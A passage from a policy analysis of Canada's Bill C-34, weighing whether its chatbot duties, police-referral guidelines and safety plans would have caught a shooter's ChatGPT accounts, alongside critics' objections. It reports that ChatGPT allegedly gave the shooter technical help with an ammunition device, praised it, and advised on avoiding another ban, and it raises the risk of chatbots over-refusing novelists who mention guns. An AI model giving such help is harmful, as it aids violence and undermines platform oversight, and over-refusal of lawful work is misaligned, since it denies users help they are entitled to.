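The definitions leave a larger gap. Content "incites violence" under the bill only if it actively encourages or threatens violence. Training and expertise count as harmful only in connection with terrorism or violent extremism, which the bill limits to acts with a political, religious or ideological purpose. ChatGPT's alleged help with the ammunition device was technical, and nobody has publicly established that the shooter had such a purpose. The repair advice might therefore not be covered, even though it could have done more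 harm than the compliment on the device, which might count as encouragement. Advice on avoiding another ban isn't on the list of harmful behaviour either, though the government could add it by regulation.

The bill would require the Commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should" notify the RCMP, but companies would have no duty to follow them. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. That threshold is much lower than the credible and imminent risk OpenAI required in 2025, and it doesn't mention timing. The first account would probably have met it, since several OpenAI staff had feared real violence.

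Each company would also have to give the Commission a digital safety plan. The plan would include the company's criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, how many notifications it had made, which forces it had notified and in what circumstances. The words "if any" weaken this requirement, because a company with no criteria could comply by saying so. The public version would leave out the circumstances, but the public would still learn more from it than from the single total that OpenAI has published.

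Most of these measures would have missed the second account, because the bill doesn't require companies to search for harmful content and they can't refer users they haven't noticed.

| Proposal | Who reports what to whom | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma's Criminal Code changes | No reporting; prosecutors could more easily charge companies and individuals | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |
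| Owen and Hayes | Companies give a regulator their risk assessments and safety plans | Covers OpenAI's policy, but wouldn't force a referral | Covers ChatGPT's design |
| C-34: police guidelines | Companies "should" tell the RCMP about users who may kill or seriously injure someone | Probably covered, but not binding | Covered only if OpenAI noticed it |
| C-34: safety plans | Companies tell the Commission their referral criteria and totals | Covers the criteria, but wouldn't force a referral | Same |
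| C-34: chatbot duties | No reporting about users; companies must make replies safer | Covers suicidal talk and any encouragement | Same, but technical help is doubtful |

The bill would require social media companies to keep violent or extremist content for a year after blocking it in Canada, so that police could still obtain it. The bill's division on chatbots has no such rule, although OpenAI still had the shooter's conversations after the attack. The bill would also let employees complain to the Commission about their company's safety measures and ask it to keep their names secret. The OpenAI staff who lost the argument in June 2025 might have used this provision, but only "a person in Canada" can complain, which seems to exclude reviewers in San Francisco.

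### Objections to the bill

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objects in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) that the bill leaves dozens of important issues to regulations. One MP replied in the House that settling them all would produce a 1,500-page bill, which Geist found implausible. Some delegation makes sense for chatbots, because a detailed statute about a product that changes every few months would soon be out of date. Delegation is harder to defend for police referrals, because MPs are voting on the system without knowing when companies will be expected to report someone.

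The Canadian Civil Liberties Association expects platforms to suppress controversial but lawful expression to avoid fines, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*. *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article in the Epoch Times, makes a similar argument about chatbots. It argues that AI companies facing unclear duties and penalties of up to 3 per cent of global revenue will put avoiding penalties ahead of their users' privacy. The maximum fine rises to 5 per cent of revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, for offences such as defying an order of the Commission, according to Fasken's *Government of Canada introduces the Safe Social Media Act* (2026).

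Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, answered critics at the House of Commons heritage committee on 1 December. *Government open to amending digital safety bill* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that he considers the bill's protections for free expression adequate but is open to "reasonable" amendments. The bill's text partly supports his view, since it doesn't require companies to search for harmful content and it requires the Commission to take expression and privacy into account when writing its guidelines.

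His answer is weaker on chatbots than on social media. The social media division lists factors for judging whether a company's measures are adequate, and it exempts companies from measures that unreasonably limit expression. The equivalent duties for chatbots include neither the factors nor the exemption, so nothing in the chatbot division would discourage a cautious company from refusing to help any novelist who mentions a gun.

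Matt Hatfield, director of the digital rights group OpenMedia, asked the committee to make companies assess how their safety measures affect privacy and expression, and to make the Commission give written reasons on the same points. According to Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC*, Hatfield also wanted MPs from all parties to vet the commissioners, because the new body would be structurally less independent than the federal privacy commissioner. Their independence matters for police referrals because they would write the guidelines on when to report someone.

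Other critics think the bill does too little. Sharma said in June that it couldn't come soon enough but fell short of what her province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step but said its effect depends on the details.

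Miller cited Tumbler Ridge in his testimony, but the committee has spent much of its time on other matters. The main disputes concern a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hate speech, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The age limit wouldn't apply to ChatGPT, and Van Rootselaar was already too old to be covered by it when OpenAI banned her.

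As of 5 December, the committee had one day of public testimony left, and it will consider amendments in the new year. The Liberals have a majority, so Miller will largely decide which amendments pass. Once Parliament passes the bill, the cabinet must still bring it into force, and the new Commission must write the police guidelines. Until then, OpenAI will keep setting its own referral threshold in Canada.
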